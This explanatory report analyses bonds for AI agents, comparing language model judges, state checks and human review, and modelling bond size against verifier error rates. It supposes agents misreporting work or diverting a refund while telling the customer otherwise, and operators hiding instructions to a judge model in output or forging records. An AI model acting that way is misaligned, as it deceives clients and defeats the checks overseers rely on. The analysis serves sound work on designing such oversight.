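# Deciding when an AI agent forfeits its bond: language model judges, state checks and human review

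## What an agent's bond is and what its verifier must decide

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as calling other programs, moving money, editing files or writing to people. Agents make mistakes and sometimes report work they did not do. People who hire an agent often know nothing about it. One answer to this problem is a bond, which is money that the agent's operator (the person or firm that runs it) deposits before the task starts and loses, in part or in full, if the agent fails. This loss is called forfeiture, or slashing among people who build blockchain systems.

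Somebody then has to decide whether the agent failed. The client is the person, firm or other agent that commissions the task, and the obligation is the written statement of what the agent must and must not do. The verifier compares events with the obligation and returns a verdict of success or failure. It may be a language model judge, which reads the obligation and evidence of the work. It may be a state check, a program that reads an external system, such as a shop's payment records, and compares what it finds with the required state. The program usually reads the system through an API, which lets one program query another. The verifier may also be human review, in which one person, an expert panel or a body of voters gives the verdict.

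The evidence usually includes the trajectory, the record of the agent's actions and observations during the task. It often also includes a self-report, the agent's own account of what it did. The wrongful forfeiture rate, α, is the probability that the verifier rules failure when the agent met the obligation. The missed failure rate, β, is the probability that the verifier rules success when the agent did not meet it.

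### A $40 refund

Suppose a shop hires an agent to settle a complaint about an item that arrived damaged. The agent must refund $40 for the item, leave the shipping charge alone, and send the customer an accurate explanation. The shop pays the $20 fee in advance, and the agent's operator posts a $100 bond. If the verifier rules that the agent succeeded, the operator gets the bond back and keeps the fee. If the verifier rules that the agent failed and the operator forfeits the whole bond, the operator loses $80, before counting the cost of the work. Whether $100 is a sensible bond depends on how often the verifier wrongly rules success and how often it wrongly rules failure.

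The obligation is short, but no verifier sees all of it equally well.

| Part of the obligation | State check | Language model judge | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of $40 | Reads the amount and status in the payment system | Depends on the evidence in front of it, which may be only the agent's word | Can look it up, given access |
| Shipping charge untouched | Reads it, if the system lists shipping separately | Depends on the same evidence | Can look it up, or ask the shop |
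| Explanation sent | Can confirm that a message left the mail system | Sees the text if the trajectory contains it | Sees the text, and can ask the customer |
| Explanation accurate | Can match figures and set phrases, little more | Can compare the text with the evidence | Can compare the text with the evidence and go looking for more |

The last row is hard to check because a verifier can't call the explanation accurate without knowing why the customer got only $40. The reason is probably in the shop's returns policy, which no payment API holds.

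### How a bond differs from escrow, insurance and reputation

In escrow, a third party holds the client's payment until the work passes. The money at risk belongs to the client, and the worst that can happen to an agent that fails is that it earns nothing. The developer of AgentBond, a prototype that adds bonds to escrow, complained about this in the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, a draft standard for escrowed jobs between agents. For the refund agent, escrow would do even less, because the shop has already paid the fee. The proposal for *ERC-8210*, a companion draft about collateral, starts with a buyer who pays $10,000 for a data analysis that never arrives. Escrow returns the $10,000, but the buyer may still lose whatever they meant to do with the analysis.

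Insurance covers such losses from a pool that many policyholders pay into. When one agent fails, the other policyholders each bear a little of the loss, and its operator pays only the increase in its next premium. A bond instead puts the loss on the party that could have prevented it, but the client can recover no more than the operator deposited.

An agent with a reputation to protect risks losing future income rather than a deposit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the private threshold that a client sets for a given task. But a public history can be very cheap to fake. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the agent reviews that had accumulated on three blockchains by 13 May 2026. The median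 cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. By the paper's detection method, between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, behaved like coordinated sets of fake accounts.

A bond is harder to fake than a reputation because the operator has actually deposited the money. Reputation has the advantage of outlasting the deposit. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, an agent's reputation score would still fall if a client discovered an error after the operator got its bond back.

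### Presumed success and the right to challenge

The same framework sets out how a bond would work in a dispute. Before the agent starts, the operator puts a stake into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. Once the agent delivers the work, the contract treats the work as successful unless the client objects within a fixed challenge window. To object, the client must post a bond that matches the agent's. The parties then try whatever automatic resolution they have agreed on. If that fails, a panel of human experts or AI agents rules on the dispute, and the contract releases or slashes the stake according to the ruling.

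Suppose the agent also refunded the shipping charge. The shop would have to notice within the window and put up $100 to dispute a few dollars. Many shops would let it go, and the contract would record a success that nobody had checked. Under presumed success, β therefore covers every failure the client missed or thought too small to dispute, as well as the panel's mistakes. One reason for the matching bond is that clients can lie too. Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats to such markets a client that reports false failures to damage a competitor's agent.

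They also want the parties to plan verification before work starts, by splitting the task until each piece suits an existing check. They sort tasks by how hard the outcome is to validate and how far success is a matter of preference, and they would keep strict yes-or-no contracts for objective tasks. The refund agent's job would split into the payment, which is objective, and the letter, which is more a matter of preference. They propose this workflow without reporting a trial of it, and they don't specify the size of the stake or how sure a panel must be before it takes the money.

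A smart contract can confirm that a deposit arrived or that two numbers match, but it cannot tell whether a letter misleads a customer. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that contracts between agents therefore need an AI judge to assess complex outputs. Their wider concern is that general intelligence might first emerge from many limited agents trading tasks, and they treat the rules of that market as one of four layers of protection. Their argument for an AI judge establishes that something must read the output, but not how well a language model does so. They also call for people to verify financial transactions and outside messages before these reach real systems. For the refund agent, a person would have to approve both the payment and the letter in advance, which would leave much less need for a bond and much less reason to hire an agent.

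### What the draft standards leave open

Developers propose common interfaces for programs on Ethereum and related blockchains in documents called Ethereum Requests for Comments (ERCs). Three draft ERCs cover parts of a bonded task.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) specifies how the agent is paid. The client locks the fee in a contract and names a single evaluator. The provider, their term for the agent doing the work, submits a reference to the finished job. The evaluator then either marks the job complete, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. There is no appeal. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject jobs as it pleases, and they allow the client to act as evaluator. If the evaluator doesn't decide before the job expires, the client can reclaim the fee, even if the provider has delivered. Inaction therefore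 favours the client, whereas under presumed success it returns the agent's stake. A designer who adds a bond to this escrow has to choose between the two defaults, and the choice may matter as much as the quality of the verifier.

The provider posts nothing under ERC-8183, and this is the gap that *ERC-8210* aims to fill. An agent funds an account and locks part of it for one job, in favour of a named beneficiary. If things go wrong the beneficiary files a claim with evidence, and a resolver approves or denies it. The draft provides for three sorts of claim:

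- the job ended in rejection or expired;
- somebody has formally disputed the evaluator's decision;
- the job passed but the money never moved, through the agent's fault.

The first of these depends on the evaluator's verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. Claims over disputed decisions draw on the agent's own deposit, so they don't help an agent whose good work an evaluator rejected. A commenter on the proposal also pointed out that one person could control both the agent and the evaluator, approve worthless work, and collect the fee and the bond. The proposal's author conceded that the rules as written would block the client's claim in that case, since the job would show as complete.

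The other open problem is deciding who is at fault. If the payment processor is down on the evening the refund is due, the customer doesn't receive the $40 and the obligation is unmet, but it is not obvious that the operator should lose $100. ERC-8210's author asked for advice on this problem because it is often impossible to tell an agent's fault from an infrastructure failure using raw blockchain records alone. The draft calls for a statement from a recognised source, so whoever makes the statement has to decide. Unless the obligation specifies who bears the risk of outages, the verifier must decide who is to blame as well as what happened.

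*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes public registries for agents' identities, for reviews and for validation. In the validation registry, a validator posts an answer between 0 and 100 about a piece of work. The registry stores the answer without checking it, and the draft leaves incentives and slashing to the scheme the validator belongs to. Under a later wording on Ethereum's standards site, the agent's side must request validation and name the validator. The validator may answer the same request more than once. A bond contract that relied on this registry would need its own rules for which validators count, which answer is final, and how to treat an intermediate answer such as 60.

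A fourth proposal, *PACT* (Sharma, 2026), comes from outside the Ethereum series and is more explicit about bonds. This draft, which an individual submitted to the internet's main standards body, requires the seller of the work to post a bond, which the seller loses if fraud is proven or if it loses in arbitration. A successful challenger receives only its costs and a small bounty, and the rest goes to a neutral destination, so that neither side profits much from a verdict of failure. AgentBond instead sends the slashed bond to the client, which compensates the victim but also gives every client a reason to allege failure.

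Sharma also specifies that when a task's plain-language description conflicts with its acceptance test, the test takes precedence. This rule is sensible, but if the shop's test covers only the $40, an agent that refunds $40 and sends the customer a false explanation has met its contract.

### What is running

ERC-8183 has "Draft" status, as ERC-8004 did at the end of April 2026. ERC-8210 was not in the official repository that spring. Developers have still built on the drafts, though mostly on the parts that involve no bond.

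The identity and review registries of ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and by mid-May more than 170,000 agents had registered on the three chains that Xiong and colleagues examined. Over the same period, they found no confirmed deployment of the validation registry on a main network, where the money is real. The developer of CardZero, a payment wallet for agents, reported in the *ERC-8183* thread that its ERC-8183 escrow had been running on Base since April 2026. It was still in beta, and the developer advised users to keep less than $100 in a wallet until an outside audit. Its evaluators are a person who approves the work by hand, a program that checks that the deliverable has the right structure, and a program that sends a request to the provider's web address and looks for the expected reply. By this account, human review and simple automatic checks already release payments,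 but no agent forfeits a deposit when its work is rejected.

A news item on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's site, *BNB Chain Launches First Live ERC-8183 SDK for AI Agent Commerce*, described a toolkit that was then on a test network, where the coins have no value. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that the toolkit sends disputes to a system based on UMA, in which token holders vote.

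Bonds appear almost entirely in prototypes. AgentBond has six contracts on an Ethereum test network, and three reviewers decide each dispute by majority. Another ERC-8183 test deployment required evaluators rather than agents to stake tokens, and its developers dropped staking when they redeployed it ahead of an audit. The nearest thing to a working agent bond is a system on Base that AgentChain's builders say they have shipped. By their account in the *ERC-8004* forum thread, a worker locks collateral, any watcher can dispute the result, and the loser is slashed. The system covers computation, where a dispute can narrow down to one step that a machine can prove right or wrong, which isn't possible with letters to customers.

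None of these accounts records an agent losing a real-money bond over a disputed task, though it may have happened without anyone posting about it. The accounts therefore provide no past forfeitures from which to estimate α and β, and evidence about the verifiers has to come from settings where less was at stake.

### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

People call verdicts on agents' work non-deterministic, and they can mean quite different things by it.

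They may mean that the same input can give different verdicts. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two runs on the same file can give different results, and the company behind the model may change it between disputes. In the discussion of *ERC-8210*, one participant wanted every verdict to record the exact model version that produced it, so that others could notice when an update shifted the pattern of verdicts. People also vary, both from each other and from day to day.

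Or they may mean that the world changes while the verifier is checking it. A refund can be pending at noon, complete the next morning, and back in the shop's account a week later because the customer's card had expired. A format for verification records, mentioned in the same discussion, requires an expiry date for this reason. Its proposer considered a two-day-old check on a currency swap worthless.

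The remaining meaning concerns the standard. Suppose the agent writes to the customer, "We have refunded your purchase," when it has refunded the item but not the shipping. Two careful people who know all the facts could disagree about whether this counts as an accurate explanation, and running the verifier again will not settle the disagreement. Tomašev and colleagues note that such disagreements persist even when rubrics are precise.

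A state check is ordinary code that returns the same verdict whenever it is given the same data, but it can still be non-deterministic in the other two ways. In the most mechanical kind of verification in Sharma's draft, anyone can re-run the agent's computation on the original inputs and see whether the result matches. A state check can't be repeated like this because no one can query a payment system as it was yesterday. Unless someone saved the response, the evidence for the forfeiture is lost.

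A verifier can misread a record that is already settled. Participants in the *ERC-8183* thread described an April 2026 test of ERC-8183 in which an evaluator program failed to find a submission that was already on the blockchain, because the service it queried had fallen behind. The program then misread a transaction, looked up a blank address, got an error, and rejected the job as a precaution. Its operator said at once that this was not a genuine evaluation, but the rejection stood because the escrow allows only one verdict. No language model was involved, and if the provider had posted a bond, it might have forfeited that bond because of a parsing bug.

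Writing a state check also requires judgement. Somebody has to decide whether two refunds of $20 satisfy "refund $40", and whether a pending refund counts. After fixing the bug, the operator of that evaluator ran it again. It gave the provider's wallet a health score of 58 out of 100 and called for rejection. In a report it prepared for the next job, it gave the same company a score of 58 with the verdict "approve", on the ground that nothing negative had turned up. The two verdicts rested on different views of what a 58 means. Once such a view is in the code, it applies to every job, so a bad rule repeats the same mistake without the inconsistency that might have alerted someone.

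## How wrong verdicts limit the size of a bond

A larger bond gives an operator more reason to do the work, provided the verifier mostly takes bonds from operators who didn't do it. An honest operator who expects to lose the bond wrongly on one job in twenty will treat that risk as a cost of the job, and the cost grows with the bond. The rates at which the verifier fails good work and passes bad work therefore set both the smallest bond that motivates operators and the largest that honest operators will accept, and sometimes no bond is within both limits.

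Research papers often report "false positives" instead of the wrongful forfeiture rate α and the missed failure rate β, and the term can mean either error. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a program that searches an agent's logs for broken promises. They use "false positive" for an alarm about an agent that broke none, which corresponds to α. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations, uses the term the same way. But in tests of how well a judge recognises successful work, success is the positive result, so a false positive is failed work that passed, which corresponds to β.

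The term "false rejection" is just as ambiguous. In *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026), participants claim rewards for genuine activity, so rejecting a valid claim punishes an honest participant. In *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), customers claim compensation for damage, so rejecting a valid claim lets the operator avoid paying.

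### Two conditions on the bond

Suppose the client pays a fee w in advance. Honest work costs the operator c, cheating brings in an extra gain g, and the bond is B. An honest operator pays for the work and loses the bond with probability α, so on average it ends up with

w − c − αB.

A cheating operator skips the work, takes g, and loses the bond unless the verifier misses the failure. On average it ends up with

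w + g − (1 − β)B.

Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

(1 − α − β)B ≥ c + g.

This is the deterrence condition. The fee has dropped out because the operator keeps it either way. An honest operator must also expect not to lose money by taking the job, which gives the participation condition:

B ≤ (w − c)/α.

In the deterrence condition, a percentage point of α weakens deterrence as much as a percentage point of β. Punishing honest operators makes honesty worth less, and deterrence depends on the difference between the payoffs from honesty and cheating. In the 1980s, economists who study law enforcement found the same effect for fines, where convicting the innocent weakens deterrence just as acquitting the guilty does. If α and β add up to 100%, an agent forfeits its bond equally often whether or not it cheats, so the bond deters nobody.

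α does further damage through the participation condition, where β doesn't appear at all. In a model of firms that invest in innovation, Immordino and Polo (2008) found a similar asymmetry. Wrongful findings of a violation discouraged the firms' effort, while missed violations encouraged it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a proposal for the institutions of an agent economy, describes the choice of slashing amounts as a problem of this form, in which the designer limits misconduct while keeping participation worthwhile. It leaves the solution to future work.

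The conditions rest on the assumption that honest work always meets the obligation and cheating never does. Operators are also assumed to be risk-neutral (they care only about their average return), to be able to afford the bond, and not to expect to deal with the client again.

### The $40 refund in numbers

In the refund example, the fee is $20. Suppose honest work costs the operator $5, and a cheating agent could send the $40 to an account its operator controls while telling the customer that the refund is on its way. Then w = 20, c = 5 and g = 40.

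| α | β | Smallest bond that deters cheating | Largest bond an honest operator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | $60 | $300 |
| 20% | 20% | $75 | $75 |
| 25% | 20% | $82 | $60 |

With the error rates in the top row, the $100 bond from the original example works well because an honest operator expects to make $10 and a cheat expects to lose $20. When both rates are 20%, only a $75 bond satisfies both conditions, and when α reaches 25%, no bond satisfies them.

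Hua and colleagues measured an α of 6.7% and a β of 36.4% for their log-checking program. Those rates would allow a bond between about $79 and $224 if the program did as well on refunds as on their test tasks.

Putting the two conditions together gives the highest α at which any bond can work:

α ≤ (1 − β)(w − c)/(w + g).

For the refund, α can therefore be at most a quarter of the share of failures that the verifier catches. For a $400 refund with the same fee and β at 20%, α would have to be below 3%. Bonds are therefore hardest to use when an agent handles a lot of money for a small fee, as it would in much of the work people want agents to do.

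The shop can require a larger bond if it pays a higher fee. At α = 25% and β = 20%, a fee of $26 makes an $82 bond acceptable to an honest operator. The extra $6 compensates operators for the verifier's mistakes, and the shop pays it on every job, including the many that end without trouble.

Honest operators may not want a job even if honesty is the best strategy once they have taken it. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that honesty is strictly the best strategy whenever a challenger can prove a wrong result and profit by doing so, which may be right about an operator who has already taken the job. But with a $20 fee, an $82 bond and the error rates in the bottom row of the table, an honest operator loses about $5.50 on average and a cheat about $5.60, so a sensible operator would turn down the job even though honesty is better by ten cents.

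The reverse can happen near the bottom of the workable range. With α at 5% and β at 20%, a $60 bond makes honest work as profitable as cheating for an operator that can do the work. An operator that can't do the work still makes $12 on average by taking the job and stealing the refund. To keep such operators out, the shop needs a bond of more than $75.

β also varies with the kind of cheating. *AgentCity* (2026), a governance design for agent economies, assigns different detection probabilities to different attacks. For work that has the right format and the wrong meaning, it gives a simple comparison of digital fingerprints almost no chance, a two-out-of-three check with language model judges 33% to 67%, and a human reviewer 70% to 90%. If we treat these figures as assumptions and keep α at 5%, the smallest bond for the refund job is between $73 and $161 with the language model judges and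 between $53 and $69 with the human. The fingerprint comparison can't support a bond at all against this kind of cheating, though AgentCity expects it to catch a substituted file almost every time. A client has to size the bond for whichever way of cheating pays best.

The shop can save on verification by checking only some jobs, but it then needs larger bonds. If it verifies one job in five at random, honest operators and cheats both forfeit a fifth as often, which multiplies both limits by five. The range of $60 to $300 becomes $300 to $1,500. This resembles an old recommendation in the economics of law enforcement, to raise fines and spend less on catching people. Verifying fewer jobs doesn't make a bond work for a job where none worked before, and it requires operators to have five times as much money available.

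### Most forfeitures can be wrongful

A bond can satisfy both conditions even when most forfeitures fall on innocent operators. Suppose agents complete 2,000 jobs and meet the obligation in 95% of them. With α at 5%, the verifier wrongly fails 95 of the 1,900 good jobs. With β at 20%, it catches 80 of the 100 bad ones. So 95 of the 175 forfeitures, or about 54%, are wrongful.

The share of forfeitures that are wrongful rises as agents comply more often. If 99% of the jobs meet the obligation, 99 of 115 forfeitures are wrongful, or 86%. If a bond deterred all cheating, every forfeiture would fall on an honest operator. At 95% compliance, α would have to be just under 0.5% for nine forfeitures in ten to be deserved.

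Hua and colleagues ran an agent called OpenClaw on a set of simulated office tasks. A vote among three language models labeled only eight of the runs as policy violations and 51 as compliant. When given fuller logs, Hua and colleagues' program caught three of the eight violations but also flagged five compliant runs, so five of its eight alarms were wrong by those labels. In all five cases, the program had applied a rule more literally than the three models had. For example, it required the agent to read a document before sharing it, even when the user had asked the agent to share it.

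Deterrence doesn't depend on this proportion, but the proportion will probably matter to an operator who has just lost $100, and to anyone who reads a forfeiture as evidence of bad character. It is also a reason to review a case again before transferring the money.

### Paying to mislead the verifier

So far β has been a fixed property of the verifier, but an operator may be able to raise it. It might hide instructions to a language model judge in its letter to the customer, forge a record, or bribe a reviewer. Suppose that spending m raises the missed failure rate from β to β′. A manipulating cheat then ends up with w + g − m − (1 − β′)B, and the deterrence condition becomes

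(1 − α − β′)B ≥ c + g − m.

With m = $5 and α still at 5%, if manipulation raises the missed failure rate from 20% to 70%, the smallest bond that deters cheating rises from $60 to $160, which an honest operator would still accept. If manipulation raises the rate to 95%, a cheat forfeits 5% of the time, as often as an honest operator, and no bond is large enough. Above 95%, a cheat forfeits less often than an honest operator, so a larger bond favours the cheat.

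*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reaches a related result for operators who lie to an insurer about what kind of agent they run. The penalty needed to keep them honest grows without limit as the chance of detection falls to zero. The refund job would need an $800 bond if the verifier never failed an honest agent and caught 5% of manipulating cheats. If the verifier also had a 5% wrongful forfeiture rate, that bond would not deter cheating.

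Raising the bond also raises the value of manipulating the verifier. For an operator that is going to cheat anyway, increasing the chance of keeping the bond from β to β′ is worth (β′ − β)B. An increase from 20% to 70% is worth $30 when the bond is $60, and $150 when the bond is $300. A verifier that performed well in tests with small bonds may therefore face much more determined attacks when bonds are large, and error rates measured with no money at stake may be a poor guide to β′.

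An operator that finds a reliable trick can also spread its cost over many jobs. If it spends $5,000 finding a way to fool the judge and uses it on 1,000 refunds, m is $5 for each. Honest operators have a reason to try to influence the verifier too. With a $300 bond, reducing α from 5% to 1% is worth $12 a job, more than twice what the work costs. They may spend some of that money on clearer records, which help everyone, and the rest on whatever wording happens to get favorable verdicts.

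### Who receives the forfeited money

The operator loses the same amount whoever receives the bond, so neither condition depends directly on the recipient. But who receives it affects who complains, and therefore how often honest agents have to defend themselves.

Suppose the shop receives the $100 after a verdict of failure, as in the AgentBond prototype. If a verifier rules wrongly in 5% of disputes over good work, the shop earns $5 on average from a false accusation and can make one after every job. Hua and colleagues also pay the accuser, and they point out that users may induce violations to collect the money, for instance by planting instructions that the agent mistakes for its own. A verdict of failure would then be correct, so a more accurate verifier wouldn't help. They accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it.

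The usual defence is to make accusers risk their own money. Hua and colleagues require a bond from the user, which goes to the operator if the program finds no violation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the client match the agent's whole bond. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate when watchers can profit from disputing customers' claims. If both sides post equal bonds and investigating costs little, a challenger needs a better than even chance of winning to expect a profit.

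The same calculation applies to a client who disputes an agent's work. A false complaint wins 5% of the time and a genuine one 80%. With $100 to gain, a client deposit of more than about $5.30 makes a false complaint unprofitable on average, while a genuine one remains profitable until the deposit reaches $400. A matching bond is within this range, but $10 would also be enough, and a small shop is more likely to be able to afford it. If false complaints won 20% of the time, the deposit would have to exceed $25 to deter them. Manipulation can also deter genuine complaints, because a client who expects to win only 5% of genuine disputes won't post $100 to start one.

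Burning the money, or destroying it so that nobody can spend it, removes the reward for false accusations. It also prevents a scheme that Hua and colleagues warn about, in which an operator triggers violations in its own sessions to move its reserve into its own wallet before real users file their claims. But a shop whose refund the agent stole gets nothing back. If the shop must also risk a deposit to complain, it loses money on average even when its complaint is true. Many shops would then not complain, and β would rise.

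A compromise is to pay the client its proven loss and the cost of the dispute, and burn the rest. If the refund agent steals $40, the shop recovers $40 and the other $60 is burned. At a 5% error rate, a false accusation is then worth about $2 on average, which a small deposit would outweigh. None of this fully prevents extortion, because a client can demand a few dollars for not complaining, and an operator that faces a 5% chance of losing $100 may well pay.

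The verifier shouldn't profit from a verdict of failure either. *EigenAI* (2026), a system for checking that an operator ran a language model correctly, divides slashed stakes between challengers and verifiers, and may burn the remainder or send it to a treasury. Its verifiers re-run the computation and compare the results byte by byte, so they have little room to favor the verdict that pays them. A reviewer deciding whether a letter was misleading has much more discretion, so TAO's rule of paying committee members a fixed amount whatever they decide is safer for that job.

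Even a well-designed reward may not get anyone to check. Suppose 5% of refunds go wrong, the shop and the operator each post $100, and the shop can recognise a failure once it checks. Checking a refund is then worth $3 on average to the shop, so it loses money if a check costs $4 of staff time. If nobody checks, cheating becomes profitable again, which is why TAO and EigenAI both add random audits. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated the opposite danger, in which customers inflated their claims and nobody disputed them, and found that losses rose to about five times the baseline.

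### Agents that fail honestly

The assumption that honest work always succeeds is the least realistic one. Suppose an agent that tries its best still fails with probability e, perhaps because it misreads the order or the returns policy. An honest operator then forfeits with probability α + e(1 − α − β). The deterrence condition becomes

(1 − e)(1 − α − β)B ≥ c + g,

and the largest acceptable bond becomes (w − c) divided by the new forfeiture probability.

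With α at 5% and β at 20%, if honest agents fail 10% of the time, the range of workable bonds for the refund job narrows from $60–$300 to $67–$120. If they fail 20% of the time, only a $75 bond works. Even with a verifier that makes no mistakes (α and β both zero), no bond works once honest agents fail more than 25% of the time.

If two operators offer the same service and one fails twice as often, the bond costs that operator more, and it may be right for it to leave the market. But if every available agent fails 30% of the time at a useful task, taking the full bond after each failure would leave the client with no honest agent to hire. The client could raise the fee, take only part of the bond for an ordinary mistake, or excuse failures where the agent took reasonable care. Excusing careful failures would require the verifier to judge care as well as results, and it could get either wrong.

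Work on legal error suggests that people may take more care than the harm justifies when they are unsure how a court will judge their conduct and each extra precaution lowers the risk of an adverse ruling. A bonded refund agent might ask the shop to approve every sentence of its letter, or turn down any complaint with an unusual history. The shop would issue fewer bad refunds but get less of the help it was paying for.

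### Operators with limited funds

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed parties that can't pay in full for harm they are legally liable for. They have too little reason to prevent the harm because they will never pay for all of it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish these parties from the "disappearing defendant", whom the victim can't find. The operator of an anonymous agent could easily be both. A deposit deals with both problems up to the size of the bond, because the money is there even if the operator is broke or gone.

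Wrongful forfeitures can leave even a rich operator with as little reason to take care as a poor one. Suppose a careless refund agent could damage the shop's order records and cause $5,000 of harm. A safeguard that costs $10 a job and lowers the chance of this harm by one percentage point would prevent $50 of expected harm. With α at 5%, the largest bond an honest operator accepts is $300, and with that bond the safeguard saves the operator only $2.25 on average. Unless the shop can sue for the harm the bond doesn't cover, the operator has no financial reason to install the safeguard.

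Large deposits also keep people out. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that asset requirements can improve decisions about risky activities but may undesirably exclude parties with few assets. A developer with a good agent and $50 in the bank can't post a $60 bond. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow a third party to post the money, but if the third party bears the loss, the developer is deterred only by what the third party can later recover or charge. Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe that care. A backer who can inspect the agent and set a price accordingly therefore does more good than one who charges everybody the same.

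The operator also loses whatever the deposit could have earned elsewhere. If that is 10% a year, the loss hardly matters over a week, but over 90 days it lowers the largest acceptable bond from $300 to about $200. A long challenge window therefore costs the operator money, though it gives the client more time to discover a failure. Operators who dislike risk would want a still smaller bond, since at $300 they face a 5% chance of a large loss and make an average profit of zero.

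To save capital, an operator may back many jobs with one reserve. Hua and colleagues' system does this and sets money aside for claims in the order they arrive, so later claimants may have to wait for new deposits. Copies of the same agent tend to share faults, so one bad update could break hundreds of refunds in an afternoon. In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a reserve ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. A client who sees a $1,000 reserve behind an agent needs to know how many other clients rely on the same reserve.

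### Repeat business

An operator that hopes to be hired again loses more than its bond after a verdict of failure. If the verdict also costs it $30 in future profit, the effect is the same as adding $30 to the bond. The range for the bond on the refund job therefore shifts from $60–$300 to $30–$270. The upper limit falls because a wrongful verdict also costs honest operators future profit.

Repetition also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* accounts for this in its participation condition, because a genuine participant must pass every audit to collect, and even a low error rate adds up over many audits. An agent that does 20 verified jobs with α at 5% has a 64% chance of at least one wrongful forfeiture. If a single verdict of failure permanently bars an agent from further work, few honest operators will invest much in building its track record.

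Future business is a weak guarantee of honesty when the operator can start again under a new name. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep serving clients or take what they have entrusted to it and return with a damaged or new identity. Reputation restrains the agent less when returning is cheaper and quicker. A good reputation can even make cheating more attractive, because clients trust the agent with more money. In the model, stakes make cheating more costly, but they also tie up the honest agent's capital. Only cheats lose their stakes, so the model leaves out the cost of wrongful forfeiture.

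Suppose the refund agent does well and the shop starts letting it handle $400 refunds for the same $20 fee. With α at 5% and β at 20%, the smallest bond that deters theft is now $540, but the largest that an honest operator accepts is still $300. If the operator can replace its identity for almost nothing, the risk of losing its good record won't make up the difference. The shop would have to raise the fee to $32 before an honest operator would post $540.

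## Language model judges: how they decide and how often they are right

A language model judge can give a verdict on almost any obligation, including whether the refund agent's letter is accurate. The size of the bond its verdicts can support depends on α and β, which vary widely between judges. Two papers from 2026 measured both rates and together reported values from 12% to 73% for α and from 1% to 60% for β.

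### One judgement, step by step

The simplest judge is a language model given a single prompt. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pose as a customer and look for rule-breaking by a flight-booking agent. They used a judge for four of the agent's twenty rules. The judge received the text of one rule, part of the conversation, and a record of the agent's tool calls (its requests to other programs). It had to answer "violation" or "no violation" and explain its answer in one sentence.

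Other judges work in stages. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that operate websites. It first turns the task into criteria, each worth a number of points. For the refund job, it might assign four points for refunding $40 and two each for leaving the shipping charge alone, sending an explanation, and making the explanation accurate.

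Mistakes in the criteria carry through to the verdict. Rosset and colleagues found that models often add requirements that aren't in the task. In the refund job, a model might require the letter to contain an apology. When criteria overlap, an agent can also lose points several times for one mistake, which would matter if operators forfeited their bonds in proportion to the score. A model that writes the criteria while it scores the work tends to tailor them to what the agent did, so the Universal Verifier writes its criteria before it receives the trajectory. The team attributes about half of the improvement in agreement with humans to better criteria alone.

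Next, the judge selects evidence. A long web task can produce hundreds of screenshots, too many for a model to read reliably at once, and the last few may not show the step that went wrong. The Universal Verifier scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant to each. For the refund job, these would be screenshots of the payment page, to check the amount, and the returns policy, to check the letter. If the agent never opened the returns policy, a judge that reads only the trajectory can't tell whether the letter is accurate.

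The model then receives the criteria and the evidence in a prompt and usually answers with points and reasons. The Universal Verifier does this twice, first from the agent's actions alone and then with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. It also makes a further pass to look for unrequested side effects, such as a warranty the agent bought along with the product.

The last step turns the answer into a verdict, often by comparing a score with a threshold. Suppose the bond contract treats 0.8 or more as success, the cutoff Rosset and colleagues used to convert human reviewers' scores into passes and failures. An agent that refunds $40, leaves the shipping charge alone and sends a false explanation earns eight points out of ten, so it keeps its bond. A contract that uses scores should therefore require the agent to meet some criteria whatever its total score.

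The Universal Verifier also returns two results, one for how well the agent carried out the task (process) and one for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (outcome). A competent agent blocked by a login page or a payment processor outage can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The operator pays for an outage if the bond depends on outcome, and the client bears the loss if it depends on process.

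### Judges that only read and judges that run checks

A judge that only reads a trajectory depends on what the agent recorded. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a judge that can also inspect files, run programs and look things up. It divides the work among six language model roles. One lists the claims that the agent's work depends on, and another writes what each claim requires. For the final result, that second role sees only the task and basic information from before the agent started, so the agent can't redefine success. A critic challenges any requirements that seem too loose or too strict. Of the other three, one proposes a check, one runs it, and one reviews the evidence. Ordinary code then computes the verdict, which is "unverified" if the only evidence for the final result is the agent's own record.

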